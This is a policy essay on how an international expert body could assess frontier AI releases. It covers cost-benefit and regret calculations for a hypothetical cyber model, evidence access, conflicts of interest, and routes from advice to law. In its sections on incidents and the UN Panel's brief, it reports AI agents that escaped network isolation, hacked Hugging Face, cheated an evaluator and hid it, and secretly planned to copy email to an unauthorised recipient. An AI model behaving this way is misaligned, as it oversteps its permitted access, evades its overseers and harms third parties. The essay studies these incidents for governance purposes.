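The developer with the 1-in-20 rule also reserves the right to release a model that fails a test if the expected benefits outweigh the risk. In its example, which is very close to option B, it might still give trusted parties a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use if this helped defenders more than attackers.

The argument for such an exception is that a rigid limit can increase harm. If defenders would use the model to prevent three attacks for every one it enabled, a rule that counted only the attacks it enabled would leave people less safe. A limit can also push users towards something worse. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal when they set their safety goals, because a society that rejects one source of electricity will use another.

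But an exception that the developer can invoke for itself removes the main advantage of a threshold. The developer earns money from the release, knows more about the model than anyone else, and can always find large benefits in a general-purpose technology. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to proceed despite a material risk of harm only where the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague threshold, and Google's own staff would probably not have found any product launch to violate it. The people who benefit may also be different from those who bear the risk.

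There is a stronger case for considering benefits when setting a risk limit than after a company has exceeded it. Maritime regulators did roughly this. They calculated how much benefit aviation, an industry with good data and an excellent safety record, produced for each death it risked, then applied the same ratio to shipping. They measured benefits by company revenue, which is a poor guide to the value of AI.

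An exception after a breach is easier to defend if someone other than the developer grants it and the release reduces the same kind of harm that the limit exists to prevent. Attacks that defenders use the cyber model to stop would then count in favour of releasing it, but subscription fees and time saved on office work would not.

### The running case under different decision rules

Before anyone counts catastrophes, option B costs $18 billion more than general release, and option C costs $36 billion more. The experts disagree most about how much catastrophe risk a restriction removes, so the body considers two possibilities, again with invented figures. If restriction has a weak effect, B lowers the probability of the $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and C by 0.15. If it has a strong effect, the cuts are 1.0 and 1.5 points. Each 0.1 points is worth $5 billion, which gives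 these net values compared with A, in billions of dollars:

| Option | Weak effect | Strong effect | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general release | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| B: defenders only, 6 months | −13 | +32 | 13 |
| C: no access, 6 months | −28.5 | +39 | 28.5 |

Regret is how much worse an option does than the best choice in the same situation. Option A's largest regret is $39 billion, because C is better by that amount if the effect is strong. C's largest regret is $28.5 billion, which occurs if the effect is weak. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is B at $13 billion, although B is not the best option in either situation.

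The expected values of B and C depend on p, the probability of a strong effect. In billions of dollars, they are −13 + 45p for B and −28.5 + 67.5p for C. General release is best when p is below 29 per cent, B when it is between 29 and 69 per cent, and C when it is above 69 per cent. At 50 per cent, B is worth $9.5 billion and C $5.25 billion.

Minimizing catastrophe risk regardless of cost would mean choosing C in both situations. If the effect is weak, choosing C over B costs another $18 billion and removes only 0.05 percentage points of risk, or $36 trillion for each catastrophe prevented. That is seven times the assumed damage. The same rule would also favor ever longer restrictions, because a 12-month restriction would remove more risk than a six-month one.

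A threshold at least sets a level of risk below which no further reduction is required. Suppose governments allow a release to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and C removes all the risk that general release would add. If the effect is weak, A adds 0.15 points and fails, while B adds 0.05 and passes. If the effect is strong, B adds 0.5 points, so only C passes. The body would still have to say which estimate the limit applies to. If it applied to the probability-weighted average, B would pass only if the chance of a strong effect were 11 per cent or less.

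Minimax regret is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it has two faults. It still selects B if every expert thinks a strong effect has a 1 per cent chance, even though B would then lose about $12.6 billion on average. Its choice can also change when someone adds an option that is not itself selected. Suppose the body adds the 18-month version of C, in which rivals join the restriction, and values it at three times as much as C in each situation, −$85.5 billion or +$117 billion. The largest regrets become $117 billion for A, $85 billion for B, $78 billion for C and $85.5 billion for the longer restriction. The rule now selects C instead of B, although the values of A, B and C have not changed.

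Expected value is therefore the better starting point if the members can give and defend probabilities. Minimax regret is a useful check, especially when the probabilities are little more than guesses. Here both rules select B whenever the chance of a strong effect is between 29 and 69 per cent. The body would tell governments more by reporting this range than by only recommending B.

### Reporting confidence, dissent and what would change the advice

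Suppose the body has 12 members. Eight put the chance of a strong effect between 35 and 60 per cent, two below 20 per cent and two at 80 per cent. The body could recommend B, but it should rate its confidence in each estimate separately, because one overall label such as "medium confidence" would hide which estimates are uncertain. The members may be fairly sure that a restriction costs users tens of billions of dollars but have almost no evidence on how much catastrophe risk it removes.

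Climate scientists on the IPCC also separate the probability of an outcome from their confidence in the evidence behind it. A figure of 50 per cent might come from years of data, or from experts who have no idea and chose the middle. The expected value is the same either way, but in the second case one good study could change the figure a lot, so governments should expect the advice to change.

Dissent is most useful when the report gives the reason for it. The two members who put the chance below 20 per cent would release the model to everyone because they disagree about a fact. Evidence might persuade them. Another member might accept a chance of 50 per cent and still prefer C, because she thinks governments should minimise the risk of catastrophe even if that means giving up large benefits. More data would not change her mind, and governments should settle that disagreement. The Bank of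 England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and an AI body could do the same and add each member's reasons. Members who fear pressure from their own governments might prefer to give their reasons anonymously.

The Basel Committee's report is a good model for disclosing weaknesses. It lists six reasons why the true net benefit could be higher than its estimate and four why it could be lower. An AI body should also say which of the reasons it lists would reverse its advice.

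It can also calculate what an answer would be worth. If the chance of a strong effect is 50 per cent, B is worth $9.5 billion on average. A body that knew whether the effect was strong would choose A half the time and C half the time, for an average of $19.5 billion. Finding out before the decision would therefore be worth up to $10 billion, far more than any plausible research budget for the question.

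The most important unknown for option B is how much protection vetted access gives compared with no access at all. The table uses two-thirds. At 75 per cent, the earlier assumption, B would be the best choice whenever the chance of a strong effect is between 24 and 96 per cent. At 50 per cent, B would cost half as much as C and prevent half as many catastrophes, so it would never beat both A and C, and the same is true of any lower figure.

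This share, unlike the probability of a catastrophe, depends on things people can observe within weeks, such as how many defenders' logins criminals steal and how often vetted customers misuse the model. The body could recommend B on condition that the developer gives independent reviewers its access records every month, and could state in advance how many stolen logins would lead it to withdraw the recommendation.

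## Getting evidence, staying independent and reporting in time

Monthly access records, the condition for recommending option B, are only one kind of evidence an advisory body needs from a developer. Outsiders can replace some of the rest:

| Evidence from the developer | Use in the running case | Substitute without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model before release | Measuring how far the model raises an attack's chance of success | Tests after release, or tests of similar open models |
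| The developer's own test results | Finding weaknesses that outside testers had no time to look for | Results that other developers publish |
| Incident records | Estimating how often safeguards fail | Reports from victims, journalists and security firms |
| Usage data | Estimating benefits, and misuse by vetted customers | User surveys and workplace data |

The substitutes work best for measuring benefits. For example, researchers did not need any company's records to survey US users about giving up AI. The substitutes are worst at replacing access before release, because a test on the day after release comes too late to affect the release decision.

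Incident reports that companies choose to publish are hard to turn into probabilities. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a new system for disclosing such incidents. Six incidents in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 0.6 per cent, which is 10,000 times the rate for six in 10 million. An advisory body therefore needs to know the number of runs, as well as what the company counts as an incident. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that in November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. A company with a narrower definition of an incident would have left this out and appeared safer as a result.

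The breach of Hugging Face shows how little outsiders can learn on their own. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents soon had an entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but its short, AI-generated summary could not explain how the agents had escaped. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not said when it would publish it.

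The report came out on 26 August. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also investigated at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Their summary, which Pacifici (2026) reposted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, states that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions. An advisory body should insist on the right to publish such a statement. Without one, readers can't tell whether investigators found nothing or had to leave findings out.

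Some developers will refuse to cooperate. Suppose half of all new cyber models would add $2 billion of damage a month and half would add $6 billion (both figures invented). If the body assumed the average, $4 billion, for every untested model, developers of the more dangerous models would gain by refusing tests. Developers of the safer ones would agree to tests to prove it, so the body should assume $6 billion when a developer refuses. This reasoning fails if a government prevents the test, because the missing test then provides no information about the model.

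### When a government blocks access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the first time it had left the institute out. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* summarises both events and says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. AISI had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

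On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He expected access to continue but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so the extent of the block is known mainly from press reports.

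NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. If another government can interrupt its work, a UN body should expect interruptions too. Working with several national institutes would help if one of them lost access, but much less if the US government restricted all foreign testers. The body should at least publish which institutes asked to test each model, which were able to, and who stopped the others.

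### Who chooses the experts, and who pays

The United States also voted against appointing the UN Panel's members. The UN had more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats, and three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). The General Assembly approved the 40 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States, according to Inquirer. The Republic reported that the US delegate criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Ukraine, which abstained, saw a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, which does not name the expert. Publishing how the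 reviewers scored each candidate would help answer both complaints.

Some members work for AI developers. Joelle Barral is a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal research scientist at Microsoft, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Excluding employees of AI developers would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but the Panel would also lose people who know how companies build and test their models.

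CADE reports that the secretariat relies on existing UN resources and that the resolution encourages voluntary contributions, which the UN makes public. The Panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. It does not publish the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support is in kind, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the Panel.

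Tucker and colleagues also object that the secretariat sits within the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. In July, they asked whether governments could filter the Panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. In September, the UN Panel stated that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. This statement is clear about formal powers, but it doesn't rule out informal influence, since the secretariat can provide "substantive support" at the Panel's request.

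A more serious allegation followed on 25 September in the British outlet Byline Times. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel "has close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The allegation rests on the outlet's own investigation. A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a salary from the company, and the UN can acknowledge a conflict without admitting that it changed a finding. But readers need to know who has which ties to judge how serious a conflict is.

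Members must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, but in July Tucker and colleagues found no public declarations by individual members. They compare the practice of three established bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
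- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

The first is the best example for an AI body to follow. A committee that works in private may be just as strict, but outsiders have to trust it, and an AI body would be assessing companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The body also needs rules for what members can do after they disclose an interest. A developer's employee could explain how the company's model works but take no part in estimating its risks or voting on its release, and the same should apply when the body assesses a competitor's model.

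The body can also check whether a conflict of interest affected the result. In the running case, two of the 12 members put the chance that restriction has a strong effect below 20 per cent. If both worked for the developer, the body could recalculate the median without them. It would still be between 35 and 60 per cent, the range where option B is best, so their conflict would not have changed the recommendation.

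Financial declarations miss some kinds of bias. Tucker and colleagues observe that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't question these members' integrity. Someone who has spent years studying a danger may sincerely rate it higher than others do, and someone who builds AI products may do the same with their benefits. The remedy is to appoint members with different starting views and publish an account of how the body chose its topics.

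### What the Panel said about Hugging Face

The UN Panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September 2026, 67 days after the company disclosed the breach. For the first 41 days, outsiders were waiting for OpenAI's technical report. The Panel published only 26 days later, partly because it released an unedited version and promised updates. Faster access to evidence would therefore have saved more time than faster writing.

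The Panel used disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Its summary of the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* describes agents that bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel attributes the incident partly to failures in network isolation, the handling of login credentials, monitoring and response, according to excerpts in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

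More broadly, the Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not ensure that people will keep control of more capable agents. Its concern is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. A system that fails through incompetence usually improves as it becomes more capable, but a misaligned one may use its extra ability to find loopholes and hide what it is doing.

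The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it did not treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety. It reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, without recommending any policies. This restraint is sensible after one well-documented incident, but it means the brief provides no probability to use in a cost-benefit analysis. The list of safeguards that failed is more immediately useful, because an assessor can estimate the cost of strengthening each one.

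Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the Panel was wrong to blame misalignment. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since harmful shortcuts were the logical route given a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They would rather hold companies liable than look for a technical fix. They also warn against reading the agents' messages as evidence of humanlike intentions. The Panel had anticipated part of this criticism, acknowledging that OpenAI had neglected basic security and explaining that words such as "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from corporate choices.

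The disagreement matters because the two explanations justify different spending. If poor isolation was the main problem, ordinary security measures with known prices would prevent most repeats. If training methods produce agents that work around any barrier they understand, stronger isolation would mainly delay further incidents, and research on training would be worth more. The incident is consistent with both explanations, so an advisory body should estimate the benefit of each remedy separately.

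### How often to report

Climate assessments take much longer. The four IPCC reports that dealt with the value of a life appeared in 1995, 2001, 2007 and 2014, six or seven years apart. That schedule leaves time for wide review and for governments to agree on the text, and the main findings of climate science rarely change within a year or two. AI changes too quickly for that schedule. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, they could catch up with what was then the frontier at least ten times in six years. Even an annual report could miss the entire six months when the decision about the hypothetical cyber model matters.

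The UN Panel has a faster schedule, with annual reports, thematic briefs and updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year, as the Assembly's president noted in a transcribed UN meeting. The Assembly's resolution also lets it create working groups as needed. Before governments had settled the Panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) considered in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* how it could combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. A related Oxford submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), recommends that working groups report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent topics. Each report would appear as a preliminary draft once the working group approved it, and in final form after consultation with a central committee of experts. The committee would use the groups' work to write the annual report.

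An advisory body could have separate groups for capabilities, impacts and access. In the running case, the capabilities group would test the cyber model and its rivals, the impacts group would update the estimates of benefits and damage, and the access group would track who can use the model, including security teams in poorer countries. After a new test result, one group would revise its work without reopening the whole assessment. Someone would still have to combine the groups' estimates, since a change in capability also changes benefits and damage.

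Speed is valuable because users lose benefits while they wait for a review. Suppose a developer withholds a model during a two-month review. Users lose $20 billion of benefits and avoid $8 billion of ordinary damage, for a net cost of $12 billion, excluding catastrophes. If vetted defenders can use the model during the review, the net cost falls to $6 billion, and the body also learns from watching them. The body should therefore review models during a staged release where possible, and delay release entirely only for models that look too dangerous even for vetted users.

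### Consensus, dissent and comparing policies

Negotiating a text that everyone can accept takes time and tends to remove claims that some members dispute, even when those claims matter most to a decision. But governments cannot easily dismiss a finding that experts from many countries and professions all support.

The UN Panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as agreement. But in its preliminary report, as Tucker and colleagues complain, it mostly presents a broad consensus and adds that "no member endorses every point". In the Hugging Face brief, it goes a little further and notes that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others consider it highly unlikely. That sentence would be equally true if members split 38 to 2 or 20 to 20, and a government would probably respond differently to each split.

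Members already discuss these differences in public. At the brief's launch, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", while Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. The Panel could draw the same distinction in its reports by seeking consensus on what happened and publishing the range of members' views on what may happen next. It would then spend less time negotiating forecasts. However, if the Panel publishes dissent, a government or company that dislikes a finding can quote the one member who rejected it. Stating how many members hold each view, and why, makes such selective quotation harder.

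Either of two arrangements would let governments object to the scientists' findings without being able to veto or rewrite them. The Oxford submission proposes an advisory council that could review the annual report and add footnotes. For the *International AI Safety Report*, government-nominated experts advise the chair on the content.

A body that leaves out policy comparisons still makes some political choices, but readers may find them harder to notice. Some people would restrict the body to science to avoid political disputes, and the UN Panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" (quoted in McNeil, 2026). In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions, as does advising countries on how to build computing capacity or attract investment.

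A body that compares policies may antagonise governments whose help it needs. The US delegate called the UN Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" before it had compared any policies, and the United States has shown that it can influence which foreign testers get access to American models. But a body that only reports facts is of limited use to a country with few analysts of its own. The better compromise is for the body to let governments request comparisons and to report the assumptions under which each option is best. It should also be free to add options, since a government could otherwise get the answer it wanted by leaving out the best one.

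### Signs that the process is failing

An outsider can check several things without attending the body's meetings:

- **Where the evidence comes from.** Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN Panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. If that share doesn't fall over several reports, the body is not gaining independent access.
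- **Refused requests.** Every body will meet some refusals. If it never reports any, it is either hiding them or not asking for much.
- **Dates.** For each report, an outsider can compare the publication date with the date of the decision it was meant to inform. A careful report that regularly arrives after the decision is a historical record.
- **Unanimity.** If each of 40 members had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to a finding, all 40 would agree on only about 13 per cent of findings. Members influence one another, so the real figure would be higher, but a long series of unanimous forecasts about a disputed technology would suggest that someone was suppressing disagreement.
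- **Recusals.** Some members work for AI developers, so some should step aside when the body assesses those companies' models. If nobody ever does, the conflict rules probably have no effect.
- **Changes of mind.** New models and incidents should sometimes alter the estimates. If the numbers never move, or move only in the direction that a large donor or a powerful government prefers, outsiders should ask to see the calculations.

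## Turning recommendations into binding rules

A recommendation to give the hypothetical cyber model to vetted defenders first would bind nobody, however good the evidence, until someone with legal power adopted it. Governments turn expert advice into law by adding items to a list attached to a treaty, by adopting an international standard at home, or by legislating on the advice of their own experts. Politicians weigh in at a different point in each process, and the time required ranges from months to a decade.

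### Adding an item to a treaty list

Two UN treaties, from 1961 and 1971, control drugs such as cocaine and amphetamines by placing them on lists called schedules. The schedule determines which controls governments must apply. Under guidelines that WHO (2009), the World Health Organization, proposed, a substance goes through these steps:

1. A government that has joined a treaty asks for a review, or WHO starts one itself.
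2. WHO staff collect evidence on dependence, abuse, damage to public health and medical use, and two experts check the draft.
3. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence recommends a schedule or no control. Scientists from industry may advise working groups but do not attend the committee's meeting.
4. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose members are governments, votes on the recommendation.
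5. A government that disagrees with the result can appeal to the UN Economic and Social Council, which may confirm, change or reverse it.

The committee weighs medical use against harm without assigning a monetary value to either. Under the 1961 treaty, it mainly asks whether people are liable to abuse a substance in a similar way to drugs already on the treaty's lists, with similar ill effects. That comparison is much easier than estimating total harm. An AI body could likewise compare each new model with one that governments already control.

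The treaties also separate risk assessment from risk management. The commission should in principle accept WHO's medical and scientific findings and reject a recommendation only for other reasons, such as administrative or social ones. Under the 1961 treaty, it must accept or refuse a recommendation almost entirely as it stands. Governments can therefore vote down the experts' advice, but they can't rewrite it and present it as the experts' own.

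They voted the experts down repeatedly in December 2020. WHO had made eight recommendations on cannabis in January 2019, and the commission put four of them to a vote, with the results given in UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), a statement by the UN's drugs and crime office:

| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
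| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV but keep them in Schedule I | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Move dronabinol, a psychoactive component of cannabis, to the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 |
| Remove extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 |
| Exempt products that are mostly cannabidiol, with at most 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 |

The other four failed without a separate vote because they depended on the dronabinol proposal. An AI body should therefore avoid making one measure conditional on another unless it has to.

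Even the successful recommendation changed little in practice, since cannabis is still subject to all the controls of Schedule I. The vote would have been tied if one of the 27 governments had switched sides. The commission had postponed the decision to give governments more time, and more than 600 experts from over 100 countries attended its preparatory meetings. The vote came 23 months after WHO's advice, while the rival in the running case needs six months.

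### Chemicals, where costs come last

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty with 186 parties, bans or restricts chemicals that persist in the environment. Governments nominate the 31 experts on its review committee, which works in three stages. The committee first checks whether a chemical persists, builds up in living things, travels long distances and does harm. It then judges whether the harm is serious enough to warrant global action. It considers what a restriction would cost only in the last stage.

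The Stockholm Convention's *Information on Socio-Economic Considerations* lists the costs and benefits to consider at that stage. The list would suit an AI assessment quite well, and it doesn't require anyone to add the items up in money. It covers how well each possible control would work, whether alternatives are available and affordable, how a control would affect health, farming and the economy, and how countries differ in what they can do.

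Considering costs last prevents an industry from using the cost of a ban to dispute whether its product is dangerous. This method is harder to apply to a frontier model, because who gets the model and when determines both the benefits and much of the danger. An AI committee could still decide first whether a model can carry out an attack, and then compare ways of releasing it.

Governments have followed this committee far more often than they followed WHO on cannabis. By October 2025 they had listed all 22 chemicals it had recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025). Cannabis is unusually divisive, so the contrast may exaggerate the difference between the two systems. The listing rate also overstates the committee's success, because governments can add exemptions it never recommended when they list a chemical.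 Some governments can opt out of a listing altogether, and others are bound only if they opt in.

Politics can also enter earlier, through the experts. At the committee's 2025 meeting, many members wanted to move a group of toxic brominated compounds to the next stage. Members from India, China and the Maldives objected that the evidence was not convincing, and the committee deferred the decision. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty should not stop a proposal, but this rule helps only if members agree on how much uncertainty is left. The committee can decide by majority vote and has done so for one pesticide, endosulfan.

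The reviews are slow. Chlorpyrifos, another pesticide, passed the first stage in January 2022 and reached the treaty's list in 2025. The committee agreed at its second annual meeting to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, but did not recommend listing them until its twelfth. Such delays do harm, but a chemical's properties stay the same during a review, whereas a cyber model that was exceptional at the start of a three-year review would be ordinary by the end.

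### Standards that governments adopt at home

The Basel Committee's estimate of the benefits of bank capital is a model for weighing a rare disaster against everyday costs. Under its *Charter*, the committee's decisions have no legal force. Members agree on a standard by consensus, normally after 90 days of public consultation, and commit to putting it into their own law by a set date. The standard is a minimum, so any member may be stricter.

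This works better than it sounds because the central bankers and supervisors who agree to a standard in Basel can usually write or enforce the rules at home, and they review one another's rules. But governments and legislatures can delay or change what their supervisors agreed to. The committee published its latest package between 2017 and 2019, and it was due to take effect in January 2023. In March 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) reported that about 75 per cent of member jurisdictions had implemented the standards or would do so shortly. That month, US regulators were only proposing their version, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

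AI has no comparable group of supervisors. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, could not order a developer to follow a standard it had helped to write, although the EU's AI Office could. If national AI institutes agreed on staged release, most of them would need another body to make it law.

Trade law gives international food standards extra force. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run jointly by WHO and the UN's food and agriculture agency, sets voluntary standards. But under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), a country's food rules are presumed lawful if they conform to those standards. A country that wants stricter rules must be able to justify them with science or a risk assessment. If another country complains, the dispute can go before a WTO panel.

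When the evidence is insufficient, the agreement also lets a government act provisionally on the information it has, as long as it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. A six-month staged release with a review at the end would follow the same principle, and it is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma.

However, trade law only discourages rules that are too strict. A country that lets companies sell unsafe food at home breaks no trade rule, and neither would a country that let its developers release any model. The food agreement also doesn't cover software. A similar agreement for AI would mainly protect a cautious country from the complaint that its safety rules were a disguised barrier to foreign models. That protection would be worth having, but the agreement wouldn't make other countries cautious.

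### From California's expert report to SB 53

California moved much faster. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academics and policy experts for advice. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025, took comments, and finished it in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles and endorsed no particular bill. Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, in September 2025, a little over three months after the final report and a year after he asked for advice.

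SB 53 draws on the report, but some of the recommendations survived better than others:

| Recommendation in the report | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices and testing before release | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| The state should protect whistleblowers | Protection for staff whose job involves managing the most serious risks |
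| Developers should report harm that occurs after release | Reports to the state's emergency office on four kinds of serious incident |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | Companies must disclose what part outside evaluators played, but need not use any, and evaluators get no new protection |
| Companies should disclose how they acquire data and what effects their models have | Not included |
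| Thresholds should fit the purpose of a rule and change over time | Limits based on computing power and company revenue, which a state agency reviews each year |

The binding rules preserved the recommendations on transparency best and those on independent checking worst, probably because publishing a document burdens a company less than letting outsiders test its product. The rules also fall far short of requiring cost-benefit assessment. Bommasani and colleagues put the balance between benefits and material risks first among their principles, but SB 53 requires developers to describe only the risks.

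The incident reports would be of limited use to an advisory body because they could miss nearly all of the ordinary damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. General release of the hypothetical model adds $4 billion of damage a month, but through thousands of attacks that each cause about $2 million, far below that threshold.

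Politics influenced the process twice. The governor's veto came before the advice, so the experts knew roughly what he would accept. The legislature then chose which principles to use, because nothing required it to accept or reject the report as a whole. That freedom is one reason the law passed so quickly, and it is also why the legislature could drop outside evaluation.

State rules can spread without a treaty. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that California and New York have coordinated on how to define an AI incident. Their article summarises a meeting of officials and experts in July 2026, where participants warned that different definitions would make incidents hard to compare across jurisdictions.

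### What exists for AI

Despite much international discussion of AI governance, there is very little international law on it. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, which, according to CADE, captures "emerging areas of convergence". The summary does not bind any government, and the dialogue's present mandate covers only one more meeting.

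The dialogue has no recommendation to adopt, because the UN Panel's co-chairs deliberately made none. They thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. WHO's drug committee, by contrast, gives governments a proposal they can vote on, such as moving a substance from one schedule to another. Before any vote on the UN Panel's work, somebody would have to turn its description of the evidence into a proposal, and no one has that job.

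One binding AI treaty exists. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no list of controlled models and no committee that could propose additions.

The EU has the most direct link between experts and enforcement. Its scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that poses a systemic risk. The office is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert. That decision is political, and a Commission worried about driving AI companies away could choose to do little.

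The United States chose a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on safety measures. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, so a company can reinterpret its promises or drop them when a competitor gets ahead. The accord could still matter if it made certain practices normal, since legislators find it easier to require what most companies already do.

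In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments are not enough. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, they want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities. It would also keep a register of significant security incidents, and the register should eventually be public. Developers would at first keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight.

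The UN Panel that Yoshua Bengio co-chairs declines to recommend policies, so its members apparently have to do that elsewhere, as Bengio did when he signed the letter. The register would be especially useful to an advisory body if companies also had to report how many runs they had made. Containment is also probably easier to agree on than a release date, because it makes testing more expensive but doesn't by itself keep a finished product from the public. For the same reason, it would do nothing about criminals who use the model after its release.

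### The United States, China and the EU

The US government prefers to keep control of frontier AI at home and avoid formal obligations. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. In Geneva, the US representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and freedom, which are the administration's main reasons for opposing stricter rules. The earlier US vote against the UN Panel's members is consistent with this position.

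Still, Washington does not leave every release to the developer. Participants at the July meeting referred to a government hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, which had made other countries nervous about their access to American models. The government seems to object less to controlling releases than to sharing that control with others.

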